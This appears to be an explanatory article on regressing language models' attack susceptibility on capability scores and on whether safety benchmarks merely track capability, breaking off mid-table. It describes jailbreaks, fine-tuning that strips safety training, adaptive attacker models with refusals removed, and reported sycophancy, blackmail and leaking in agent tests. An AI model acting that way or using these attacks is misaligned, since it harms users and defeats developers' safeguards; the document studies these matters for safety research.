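# Regressing attack susceptibility on capability scores across many language models

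## What is regressed on what, and why?

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model most of its general ability, such as knowledge, reasoning and coding skill. Alignment training then aims to make it helpful, honest and unwilling to do harm. A chatbot mostly learns at this stage to refuse requests for weapon instructions, for example. Attackers try to bypass or remove this training, and some models resist them far better than others. To look for a statistical explanation, several research groups have run the same attacks on dozens of released models from different companies. They then check whether the attacks succeed more or less often on models that score higher on tests of general ability.

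A jailbreak changes only the input. It is a prompt that gets the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and it leaves the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged. A fine-tuning attack changes the weights by continuing the training on chosen data until the safety behaviour weakens or disappears. The attacked model is then no longer the one the developer released, so a researcher needs a measurement from before the attack to compare it with.

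It takes some care to separate jailbreaking from misalignment caused by fine-tuning. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on harmful datasets, then tested them with prompts that themselves invited bad behaviour. High scores might therefore have come from the prompts rather than the training. To check, they also fine-tuned a control version of each model on the same training prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no misbehaviour on the same test, so the harmful training had caused it.

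### The puzzle

Some results suggest that the best-resourced models are easier to corrupt, although one might expect the opposite because they tend to combine the most ability with the most alignment training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters (weights), on computer code with security flaws. They then scored the models' completions of sentences unrelated to code for alignment, from 0 to 10. A second copy of each model, fine-tuned on secure code, served as the control. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both training runs. Across all thirteen models, size and damage had a correlation of 0.67. Models with better alignment scores before the fine-tuning also lost more (a correlation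 of −0.60), and adjusting for size did not change that figure.

Size is only a rough proxy for capability, but there are good reasons to think capability might make models more susceptible. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 open-weight models, also found larger ones more susceptible, and offered two explanations. Larger models may learn more from each training example, including harmful ones, or their safety training may be easier to remove. As they note, misuse takes ability as well as willingness, so a capable model that has lost its refusals will give more harmful answers than a weak one that has lost them just as completely.

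The alternative is that the alignment training itself is at fault. In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, a perspective article with no regression, West and Aydin (2024) argue that teaching a model to tell good from bad more sharply may also make the distinction easier to invert, because an attacker then has one clean contrast to flip. Schreiber and Goldstein's data support this explanation less than the −0.60 suggests. Initial alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure-code copy and the secure-code copy (−0.15, far from significant), which means that well-aligned models lost more after fine-tuning whether the code was insecure or secure. Some of that larger loss is also arithmetic, because a model that falls from 9 to 4 loses more than one that falls from 6 to 4, however fragile either was.

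Comparisons between models of equal size are inconclusive. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a gap of 3.74 points, while its base model, the version without alignment training, showed a gap of 1.82. The order reverses for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, with a gap of about 0.27 for the version with alignment training and 0.67 for the base model. Each figure is an average of two training runs, so I would not rely on them heavily. The cautious conclusion is that size alone does not determine the outcome.

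A proper experiment would train models at several levels of capability and give each level several amounts of alignment training. Researchers have done parts of this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) set the starting alignment of four models through pretraining, then fine-tuned each on three harmful datasets. All four became misaligned every time, including those that had started with much lower misalignment rates. But training models from scratch is expensive, and most academic groups can't afford the full experiment.

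Pooling public models costs far less than training new ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) made the general case for it. A single model family (models from one developer that share a generation, training data and recipe) usually comes in three to five sizes, too few for a reliable trend, but pooling the families gives about a hundred models. The paper's main analysis used only base models, to avoid the complications of instruction tuning. Studies of attacks on safety behaviour have to deal with those complications, because the models with safety behaviour to attack are the ones that went through that later training.

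### One row per model

The data for a pooled study fit in a table with one row per model. One column gives the model's family, and another gives its capability score, a single number for general ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) uses one benchmark for this score, while *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combines twelve. A third column holds an alignment-training indicator, which shows how much alignment training the model had and may be only a yes or a no. The last column gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack draws a harmful answer. Some authors instead report the attack failure rate, one minus the ASR, which reverses the sign of every correlation.

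The ASR column is often less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how the answers are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and judged the answers in several ways. For attacks that put the request in a little-used language, the average ASR was 96.0% when a program looked for keywords and 2.7% when another language model graded the answers for actual harmful content. A regression can still be useful if the judge is too lenient with every model alike, but it becomes unreliable if the judge's errors depend on capability, for example if a keyword check counts a weak model's gibberish as a success.

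Here is such a table for six invented models, with a jailbreak as the attack. The alignment indicator is 0 for light training and 1 for heavy training.

| Model | Family | Capability score | Alignment indicator | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 30 | 0 | 50% |
| A2 | A | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| B1 | B | 50 | 0 | 69% |
| C1 | C | 50 | 1 | 23% |
| D1 | D | 60 | 1 | 31% |
| D2 | D | 70 | 1 | 40% |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two columns follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 to 1 (a perfect rising line). Between capability and ASR it is −0.40 here. The Spearman or rank correlation does the same calculation after replacing each value with its rank, from lowest to highest, and gives −0.41. It suits benchmark scores because the order of two models is often more trustworthy than the distance between them, and because a single extreme model cannot dominate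 it. For the thirteen real models above, Schreiber and Goldstein worry that the two largest may drive the 0.67. The rank correlation is less sensitive to extreme models and comes out at 0.65, which is some reassurance. It doesn't address their other worry, that the large models belong to particular families.

A regression coefficient is a slope and, unlike a correlation, has units. In a straight-line fit to the six models, the attack success rate falls by about half a percentage point for each extra point of capability. On this evidence, the more capable models look safer.

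Among the models with light training, ASR rises with capability, from 50% to 69%. Among those with heavy training, it rises from 23% to 40%. "Holding alignment constant" means comparing models in this way, where they differ in capability but have the same value of the indicator. The overall slope is negative only because the invented developers gave heavy alignment training to their more capable models, and heavy training greatly lowers ASR. B1 and C1 have the same capability score, but the attack succeeds three times as often on B1. Alignment training is a confounder here, meaning a variable that affects the outcome and is also associated with the supposed cause, which creates a misleading association between the two.

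### The equation

With more than a few models nobody can do this by eye, and a regression does it for all the rows at once. The standard equation is

logit(ASR) = b0 + b1 × capability + b2 × alignment + error

where b0 is a constant, b1 and b2 are the slopes that the regression estimates, and the error is whatever else moves a model's ASR.

The regression uses the logit of the ASR because an ASR must lie between 0% and 100%, while a straight line has no limits. The line through the three lightly trained models, for example, gives an ASR of 107% at a capability score of 90. The logit of a proportion p is log(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%, and it runs to infinity in both directions, so a straight line in logits never gives an impossible percentage. An increase of 0.4 in the logit raises an ASR of 50% to 60% but an ASR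 of 90% only to 93%, which is reasonable, since there are few refusals left to break. If an attack fails on every request, the logit is minus infinity, and the analyst has to adjust the ASR slightly away from 0% or model the counts of successes directly.

Fitting the equation to the invented table gives b0 = −1.2, b1 = 0.04 and b2 = −2. Ten more points of capability multiply the odds of a successful attack by about 1.5, and heavy alignment training cuts the odds to about a seventh. Without the alignment column, b1 becomes −0.02. The alignment indicator rises by 0.03 on average for each point of capability, so the capability slope then includes 0.03 × −2 = −0.06 from alignment training, and 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02.

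The same arithmetic can produce the puzzle. Suppose that capability had no effect (b1 = 0) and that alignment training made models easier to corrupt (b2 = +2), as West and Aydin fear. A regression without the alignment column would then return a capability slope of +0.06, wrongly suggesting that capability makes models easier to corrupt.

### Cause and prediction

b1 is a causal effect only if it measures how much raising one model's capability score by a point, with its alignment training unchanged, would change the log-odds of a successful attack. A regression on released models compares different models, not the same model before and after such a change, so it estimates this effect only under fairly demanding conditions.

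For b1 to measure the effect of raising a model's capability, the error term must not contain anything that both affects the ASR and is correlated with capability. For example, if the developers of strong models also train them on known attacks and the table has no column for this, b1 absorbs the effect of that training. The indicator has to track the alignment training that actually took place, since a crude one leaves some of the confounding in b1. It also should not be a result of capability. Suppose an analyst uses each model's ordinary refusal rate as the indicator, and more capable models learn to refuse better from the same training. Holding the refusal rate constant then removes part of the effect that b1 should measure. Finally, "raise its capability" has to refer to a specific change, because more parameters, more text and better training after pretraining might each add the same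 point to the score but affect the ASR quite differently.

Prediction does not require knowing why the line slopes as it does. Ruan and colleagues regressed a logit on capability measures, as here, and used the fit to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from the results of weaker models. Panfilov and colleagues likewise used their fitted curves to forecast how well jailbreaks will work against future models.

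Prediction does require that the next model be developed in the same way as the earlier ones. Suppose a seventh invented model has a capability score of 70, and nothing else is known about it. The regression without the alignment column predicts an ASR of about 35%. That is close enough if the developer gave the model heavy alignment training, as is usual, since D2 has the same score and an ASR of 40%. If the developer released it with light alignment training instead, the full equation gives 83%.

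## Do safety benchmarks measure safety or general capability?

Capability scores can be compared with any measure of safety, including ones that involve no attack. Developers often cite benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) for truthfulness, ethics or bias as evidence that a new model is safer. Ren and colleagues suspected that many of these scores rise simply because models become more capable. A developer could then train a larger model, do no further safety work, and still advertise progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing, the misrepresentation of capability improvements as safety advances. To gauge the scope for this, they measured how closely scores on each of several dozen safety benchmarks track general capability.

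### Building the capability score

The study used 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, 27 base models. All had public weights, and most belonged to families such as Llama, Falcon, Yi and Qwen1.5. The study tested each model on twelve capability benchmarks, including exam questions on many subjects (MMLU), medical questions (MedQA), mathematics problems (MATH and GSM8K), logic puzzles (LogiQA) and several tests of common sense. The results form a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark.

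Next they standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has mean 0 and variance 1. Otherwise, a benchmark on which models score from 5% to 90% would count for far more than one on which they score from 70% to 80%.

Principal component analysis (PCA) then gives each benchmark a weight so that the weighted sum of a model's standardised scores varies as much as possible across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. These weights are the first principal component, and the weighted sum is the model's capability score. Here are the scores of four invented models on three invented benchmarks, with the resulting capability score in the last column.

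| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Common sense | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 25 | 60 | −1.73 |
| Q | 50 | 20 | 75 | −0.98 |
| R | 70 | 40 | 80 | 1.73 |
| S | 80 | 35 | 65 | 0.98 |

Across the four models, knowledge and maths have a correlation of 0.8, and common sense has a correlation of 0.3 with each of them. The weights w solve the equation Cw = λw, where C is the matrix of correlations between the benchmarks and λ is the largest number for which the equation has a non-zero solution. Knowledge and maths have matching correlations, so they share a weight x, and common sense gets a weight y:

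1.8x + 0.3y = λx

0.6x + y = λy

This gives λ = 1.98, x = 0.65 and y = 0.40. Common sense gets the smaller weight because it correlates least with the other two benchmarks. Model P lies 1.26 standard deviations below the mean on knowledge, 0.63 below on maths and 1.26 below on common sense, so its score is 0.65 × (−1.26) + 0.65 × (−0.63) + 0.40 × (−1.26) = −1.73. λ is also the variance of the scores. Three standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 3, so the score accounts for 1.98 / 3, or 66%, of the total.

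The last step is a rank correlation. Suppose models P, Q, R and S score 30, 45, 60 and 70 on a safety benchmark, and the capability ranking is the same except that R is above S. The Spearman correlation is 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would report as a capabilities correlation of 80%. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer, so a positive correlation means that more capable models tend to get better safety scores.

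The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. Chat model scores range from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. These scores are meaningful only relative to other models in the same analysis. They have a strong positive correlation with the computing power used in training.

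*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarises the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. A reader there, shash42, asked why a simple average wouldn't be enough. The co-author adamk replied that PCA gives more weight to the benchmarks that separate models best, but that averaging would probably give very similar results. In the invented table, averaging gives the same order as PCA.

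*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a latent factor model splits each benchmark result into a part due to shared ability and an error specific to that benchmark. PCA has no separate error term, so the quirks of individual benchmarks affect the capability estimate. This noise usually pulls a correlation towards zero, so the true link between capability and a safety benchmark may be somewhat stronger than the reported correlation. But if the safety benchmark shares a quirk with the capability benchmarks, such as the same question format, the noise can make the correlation look stronger than the true link.

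In more recent work, one dimension also dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to ten common benchmarks and 156 models, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance across a set of frontier models. Parallel analysis in the same paper, which keeps only components larger than random data of the same size would produce, retained one component. The pattern is therefore not limited to the models of 2024. It does depend on the choice of benchmarks, since ten tests that all reward knowledge and reasoning will tend to yield one strong factor.

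### The results

The table lists the main correlations with capabilities. It omits jailbreaks, whose correlations were negative, mostly weak among chat models and much stronger among base models.

| Type | Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | not tested |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 81.2% | 69.7% |
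| Oversight | GPQA | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| Moral behaviour | MACHIAVELLI (utility score) | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Moral behaviour | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% | 30.8% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 14.1% |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% | −92.5% |
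| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, chemical security | −81.1% | −90.8% |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% | −88.4% |

Tests with right answers have the strongest positive correlations with capability. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages. Researchers use both to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, but a model scores well on them by knowing or working out the answer. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises ordinary moral considerations, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. In MT-Bench, a language model grades conversations by standards meant to match human preferences. Its scores also follow capability closely, and people tend to prefer a more capable assistant's answers.

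Tests of behaviour gave different results. MACHIAVELLI puts the model into text adventure games and counts its harmful and power-seeking choices. The sycophancy test checks whether a model repeats the answer its user seems to want, and the more capable models did this more. Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while benchmarks of moral behaviour may not. They also warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation with capability, since verbal arguments of this kind had predicted it poorly.

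They offer two yardsticks for judging whether a correlation is high. Maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American school exams built to test the same skills, correlate at 81.5%, and pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average among chat models. They call anything below 40% low. The second yardstick is a little lenient because it compares one benchmark with another, while a capabilities correlation compares one benchmark with a composite of twelve, which is less noisy. The twelve capability benchmarks correlate with the composite at 83% on average, from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA, though these figures are slightly raised because each benchmark is a twelfth of the composite. By that measure, ETHICS is about as good a test of capability as a typical capability benchmark, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, is about as good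 as MATH.

The low correlations should be read with more caution. With 26 independent models, a rank correlation must exceed roughly 39% to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, so "below 40%" means almost the same as "no detectable relationship". Discrim-Eval, which tests for group differences in decisions such as awarding a scholarship, has a correlation of 33.2%, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −6% to 64%. The correlations for two of the bias benchmarks change sign between chat and base models. The bias results therefore give little evidence that capability drives the scores, but they don't show that it has no effect.

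For bias, too, the correlation with capability can depend heavily on which version of a benchmark is used. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous version, the passage does not contain the answer, and the model should say so. In the other version, the passage contains the answer, and the correlation is 76.8% for chat models because the task mostly requires careful reading. BBQ includes this version as a comparison for the ambiguous one. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported it among the safety metrics of its Gemma models.

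Scoring rules affect a benchmark's correlation with capability just as much. When chat models write their own answers to TruthfulQA and a judge model checks only whether the answers are true, the correlation drops to 32.8%. A model can score well under that rule by answering "I have no comment". When the answers must also be informative, the correlation rises to 72.9%.

Scores on older robustness benchmarks also correlate with general capability. The correlation is 81.5% for ANLI, a set of inference questions chosen because they fooled earlier models. It is 65.5% for AdvGLUE, which adds typos and swapped words to an existing language test, and 61.7% for the same test without the changes, so the changes did not separate robustness from capability.

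Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the benchmarks correlate highly with capability. They recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. In their view, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark of random numbers would have one too.

The hazardous-knowledge results don't fit easily into that count. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and a model gets a higher safety score by answering fewer of them correctly. Ren and colleagues correctly classify it as not prone to safetywashing, since a developer can't improve the score by making the model more capable. But its correlation with capability is −87.5%, which is as strong as a correlation of 87.5%. WMDP therefore belongs with GPQA in terms of what it measures, although scaling alone tends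 to make a model look less safe on it.

### Why calibration depends on the metric

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it should be right on about 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident. Two common measures of calibration lead to opposite conclusions about whether it tracks capability. For this comparison, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on the same dataset in place of the capability score, and they reversed both metrics so that higher is better. Among chat models on MMLU, the correlation with accuracy is 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for the root mean square (RMS) calibration error.

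The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take the questions on which a model has confidence c, and let a be the share it gets right. The average squared gap is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a).

The term (a − c)² is the squared calibration error. The term a(1 − a), which statisticians call refinement, depends only on accuracy, not on how well confidence matches it. It shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%.

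The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, and lower is better. Suppose a weak model is always 50% confident and is right half the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A stronger model is always 100% confident and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident by ten percentage points, but its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The overconfidence adds only 0.01 because the error is squared, while the difference in accuracy lowers the refinement term by 0.16. Across models of very different ability, the Brier score therefore mostly measures accuracy. RMS calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the overconfident model does worse on it.

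The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, since accuracy then barely changes. The contrast between the Brier score and calibration error is weaker on other datasets. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, calibration error had a 47.9% correlation with accuracy among chat models, above the paper's threshold for "low". The correlation fell to −7.0% after temperature tuning, a standard adjustment of the models' confidence. The same contrast appeared in image classifiers, with correlations of 98.5% for the Brier score and 15.2% for calibration error.

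### What a high correlation can mean

Ren and colleagues take a high correlation as a sign that the benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". That interpretation is hard to dispute for GPQA, and even clearer for the Brier score, because the algebra shows how accuracy enters the score. But a correlation across models cannot establish in general that a benchmark measures capabilities, because at least two other explanations would produce the same correlation.

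Capability may improve a real safety property. In most of Ren and colleagues' tests of hallucination, the tendency to make up facts, more capable models do better, and a model that invents fewer facts is safer for someone who relies on it. In that case the benchmark is sound and the property improves with scale. Ren and colleagues accept this possibility and argue that safety researchers should therefore focus on problems that scaling won't solve. That advice follows whichever explanation is right, provided the trend continues, but it leaves open what the benchmark measures.

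Alternatively, developers who scale their models may also align them better. Under the forum post, shash42 objected that more capable models tend to come out later, after more safety research, so the correlations may reflect how developers have behaved so far and reveal little about the benchmarks. If developers start to remove weapons knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation for WMDP will turn positive even though its questions stay the same. He added that an author could deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with extra safety training.

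The same confounding problem affects regressions of attack success. Base models provide a partial test because they lack alignment training. If that training explained why ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores follow capability, the correlations should largely vanish among base models. Instead, the correlation falls from 82.2% to 70.3% for ETHICS and from 81.2% to 69.7% for TruthfulQA, so most of the relationship remains. The sycophancy correlation hardly changes. Alignment training therefore cannot be the main reason for these trends, although stronger base models may still have had cleaner or better-filtered pretraining data.

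In his reply, adamk agreed that the correlations give no information about an intrinsic or causal connection and depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. He called them a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist with scale. An earlier draft of the paper had emphasized model classes (groups of models trained with the same mix of techniques), and he thought the method made most sense within a class or even a family. That would remove much of the confounding but leave far fewer models. The largest family among the 26 chat models, Qwen1.5, has eight members.

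The commenter nostalgebraist also discussed a diagram in the paper in which a benchmark counts as open to safetywashing when it has both a high correlation and a high slope against capability. For a straight-line fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the benchmark's standard deviation across models and divided by that of the capability score. Given the correlation, the slope therefore adds only information about how much the benchmark varies, and he suggested reporting that variation directly. For example, if two benchmarks both correlate with capability at 90%, but scores run from 40 to 80 on one and from 91 to 93 on the other, only the first gives a developer much to advertise. adamk agreed that variance was the more natural measure, and explained that the paper had focused on correlations to have one standard metric. MACHIAVELLI is a real benchmark whose scores varied little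 across the models.

### Tests on newer models

*Safetywashing* tests models from mid-2024 or earlier. It includes almost no closed models, because the probabilities that several benchmarks need were hard to get. On a reduced version of the capability score, GPT-4o scored clearly higher than every open model. Later work would therefore need to test whether the correlations still hold for newer systems.

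In the broadest check, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 instruction-tuned models, open and closed, on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, and kept 48 after dropping those with saturated or unreliable scores. It grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. If the labels are right, two benchmarks for the same concept should rank models more similarly than two benchmarks for different concepts.

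Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was strongly negative, as it was for WMDP. Desai and colleagues also used answers to individual questions to test whether a single hidden ability per model predicts its answers on two benchmarks as well as a separate ability for each benchmark does. For an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.012, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain was the same for two capability benchmarks.

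The exceptions were refusal and over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, and predicting the two kinds of benchmark with one ability gave a loss of 0.062, the largest for any pairing. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, fitted its own label far better than reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Attack success rates also measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so it is encouraging for the pooled attack studies that refusal seems to reflect more than general capability.

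Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They note that a model can miss the answer "not answerable" because of either prejudice or bad reasoning. Ren and colleagues found a weak negative correlation with capability for ambiguous questions in chat models. The results may differ because the two studies mix the question types differently or test different models.

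Two benchmarks may also correlate because they share a format, which the newer study tested and the earlier one did not. When Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by whether a language model grades the answers, sharing that feature predicted a higher correlation, and sharing a concept no longer did. When they grouped formats more finely, sharing a concept still had some effect, about half as large as that of sharing a format. In *Safetywashing*, ETHICS, GPQA and the first version of TruthfulQA all have fixed right answers, like most of the twelve capability benchmarks, which probably explains part of their high correlations. It can't explain the result for MT-Bench, because a language model grades the answers there.

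Their findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. However, they did not control for general ability before comparing the benchmarks, and they note that a dominant general factor may drive many of the correlations. They also caution that safety concepts may have several independent aspects, so two sound benchmarks for the same concept can disagree.

Results are more mixed for agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using a simpler capability score that averages standardised results on MMLU and GPQA. In R-Judge, one of their safety benchmarks, a model reads the record of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of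 its warnings that are right. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of harmless records the model correctly judges safe, had a correlation of only 0.16. As with the Brier score, the choice of metric largely determines whether the benchmark looks like a capability test. F1 is also flawed here because a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

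The figure for specificity was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had run only nine models. In another test, they counted how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour. After they added newer models, the correlation across 40 models was −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the relationship had weakened. Correlations within a single developer's models varied in sign and averaged −0.14. Models from different developers differed considerably in safety even when their capability scores were similar, which suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal.

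There are other signs that more capable agents can be less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour and found several whose creators report that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own. These reports are preliminary, and the survey did not verify them.

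## Why do pooled studies disagree about the direction?

In two pooled studies of jailbreaks, Ren et al. found that attacks succeeded somewhat more often on more capable models, while Panfilov et al. found that they succeeded less often. Panfilov et al. call the two results consistent, apparently because both correlations are negative. But Ren et al. measured how often attacks failed, so their negative correlation means that attacks succeeded more often on more capable models. The studies also differ in the strength of the attacks, the models covered and the number of tries per attack. Part of the disagreement may come from the attack success rate itself, which combines two quantities that can change in opposite directions as capability rises.

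### Willingness and ability

An attack succeeds only if the model agrees to answer and then produces something harmful. The ASR is therefore a product:

ASR = P(complies) × P(can give a harmful answer, given that it complies)

Attack success rate (ASR) is the product of a model's willingness to comply and its ability to give a harmful answer. Suppose a weak model complies with 90% of attacked requests, but only 20% of those answers contain anything harmful. Its ASR is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A stronger model with better safety training complies with 50% of the requests, but 95% of its answers are harmful, so its ASR is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.48. The stronger model looks much less safe by ASR, even though it refuses five times as often.

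The ASR rises with capability whenever ability grows by a larger factor than willingness shrinks. Ability cannot exceed 1, so this cannot continue indefinitely. A third model that complies with 10% of the requests and always gives a harmful answer has an ASR of 0.10. A study that mostly compares models like the first two will conclude that capability makes models easier to jailbreak, and one that mostly compares models like the last two will conclude the opposite. Panfilov and colleagues mention an earlier study by Huang and others that found both effects. Highly capable models refused more consistently, while weak ones often failed to produce harmful output.

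If capable models look more vulnerable because of their ability, the trend should be strongest among models that hardly refuse at all. Base models come close to this, since they have had little or no refusal training. In Ren and colleagues' data, the correlation between capability and attack failure ranges from −61.5% to −79.2% for base models, depending on the attack, and from −28.4% to −42.8% for chat models. The correlations differ similarly for plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, at −65.5% for base models and −18.2% for chat models. Willingness probably varies little among base models, so their ASR mostly tracks ability, though Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation. The two samples cover nearly the same model families, so a different mix of developers is an unlikely cause.

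The breakdown by type of request fits this explanation less well. If models were limited by a lack of technical knowledge, the trend should be strongest for requests that need it. But for jailbreak prompts written by people, the base-model correlation is −49.6% for biochemical requests and −85.5% for harassment, which takes little expertise. The biochemical requests may have been too hard for most of these models, whatever their capability score. Or the trend may reflect a more basic ability, such as writing coherent text in reply to a long and confusing prompt.

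There is some direct evidence that very small models lack this basic ability. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 models to use them as attackers. Models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters were the hardest to convert and often produced incoherent or repetitive text afterwards, although the extra training may have caused some of the incoherence.

### What a jailbreak costs the model

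An attack can also make the model less capable. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. The published example seemed to show the start of bomb-making instructions, but the full answers they obtained contained no usable information about explosives. More generally, they found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to reduce the model's capability, a loss that later papers call the jailbreak tax.

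Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic paper from May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to questions from five biology benchmarks and compared the accuracy of five Claude models with and without them. The questions were harmless, so lower accuracy should mostly reflect lost ability. On average, Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points). One reason is that many of the jailbreaks encode the request, and the weaker models often failed to decode it.

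In the invented example, these losses lower the weak model's ability from 0.2 to 0.13 and the strong model's from 0.95 to 0.88. Their ASRs become 0.12 and 0.44. The strong model now looks even worse by comparison, because its ASR is 3.6 times the weak model's, up from 2.6 times.

The trend is less regular on individual benchmarks than in the averages. The relative loss fell at every step up in capability on only three of the five. Losses were larger on tasks that need more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on the hardest reasoning benchmark and 12.0% on the one closest to plain recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40%, so even the strongest model can lose a lot on some tasks.

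The type of attack matters too. An earlier study that Zhu and colleagues cite found losses ranging from almost nothing to over 90%. The largest came from attacks in which another model rewrites the request. Panfilov and colleagues used attacks of this kind.

Zhu and colleagues studied one developer's models and measured the tax separately from whether a jailbreak gets past the safeguards. Their results therefore cover ability but not willingness, which could fall fast enough as capability rises to outweigh the smaller tax.

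### Attack strength

Ren and colleagues sent every model ready-made prompts, some written by hand and the rest produced by automated attacks on other models. These prompts don't change when the target refuses. Most of the attacks that Panfilov and colleagues used are adaptive. An attacking language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises, so its success depends on its own ability as well as the target's.

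To capture this, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line for each target:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The gap is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. b is the logit of the ASR when attacker and target are equally capable, and k measures how quickly success grows as the gap increases.

The values in the table below were not measured but calculated by applying the published k and b to the seven chat models in the Qwen2.5 family. The weak attacker scores 0.19 on MMLU-Pro, like the smallest Llama 3.2 model with its refusals removed, and the strong attacker scores 0.62, like Qwen2.5-72B with its refusals also removed. The lines explain between 54% and 81% of the variance in the logits.

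| Target | MMLU-Pro score | ASR, weak attacker | ASR, strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.16 | 82% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.31 | 48% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.33 | 53% | 99% |
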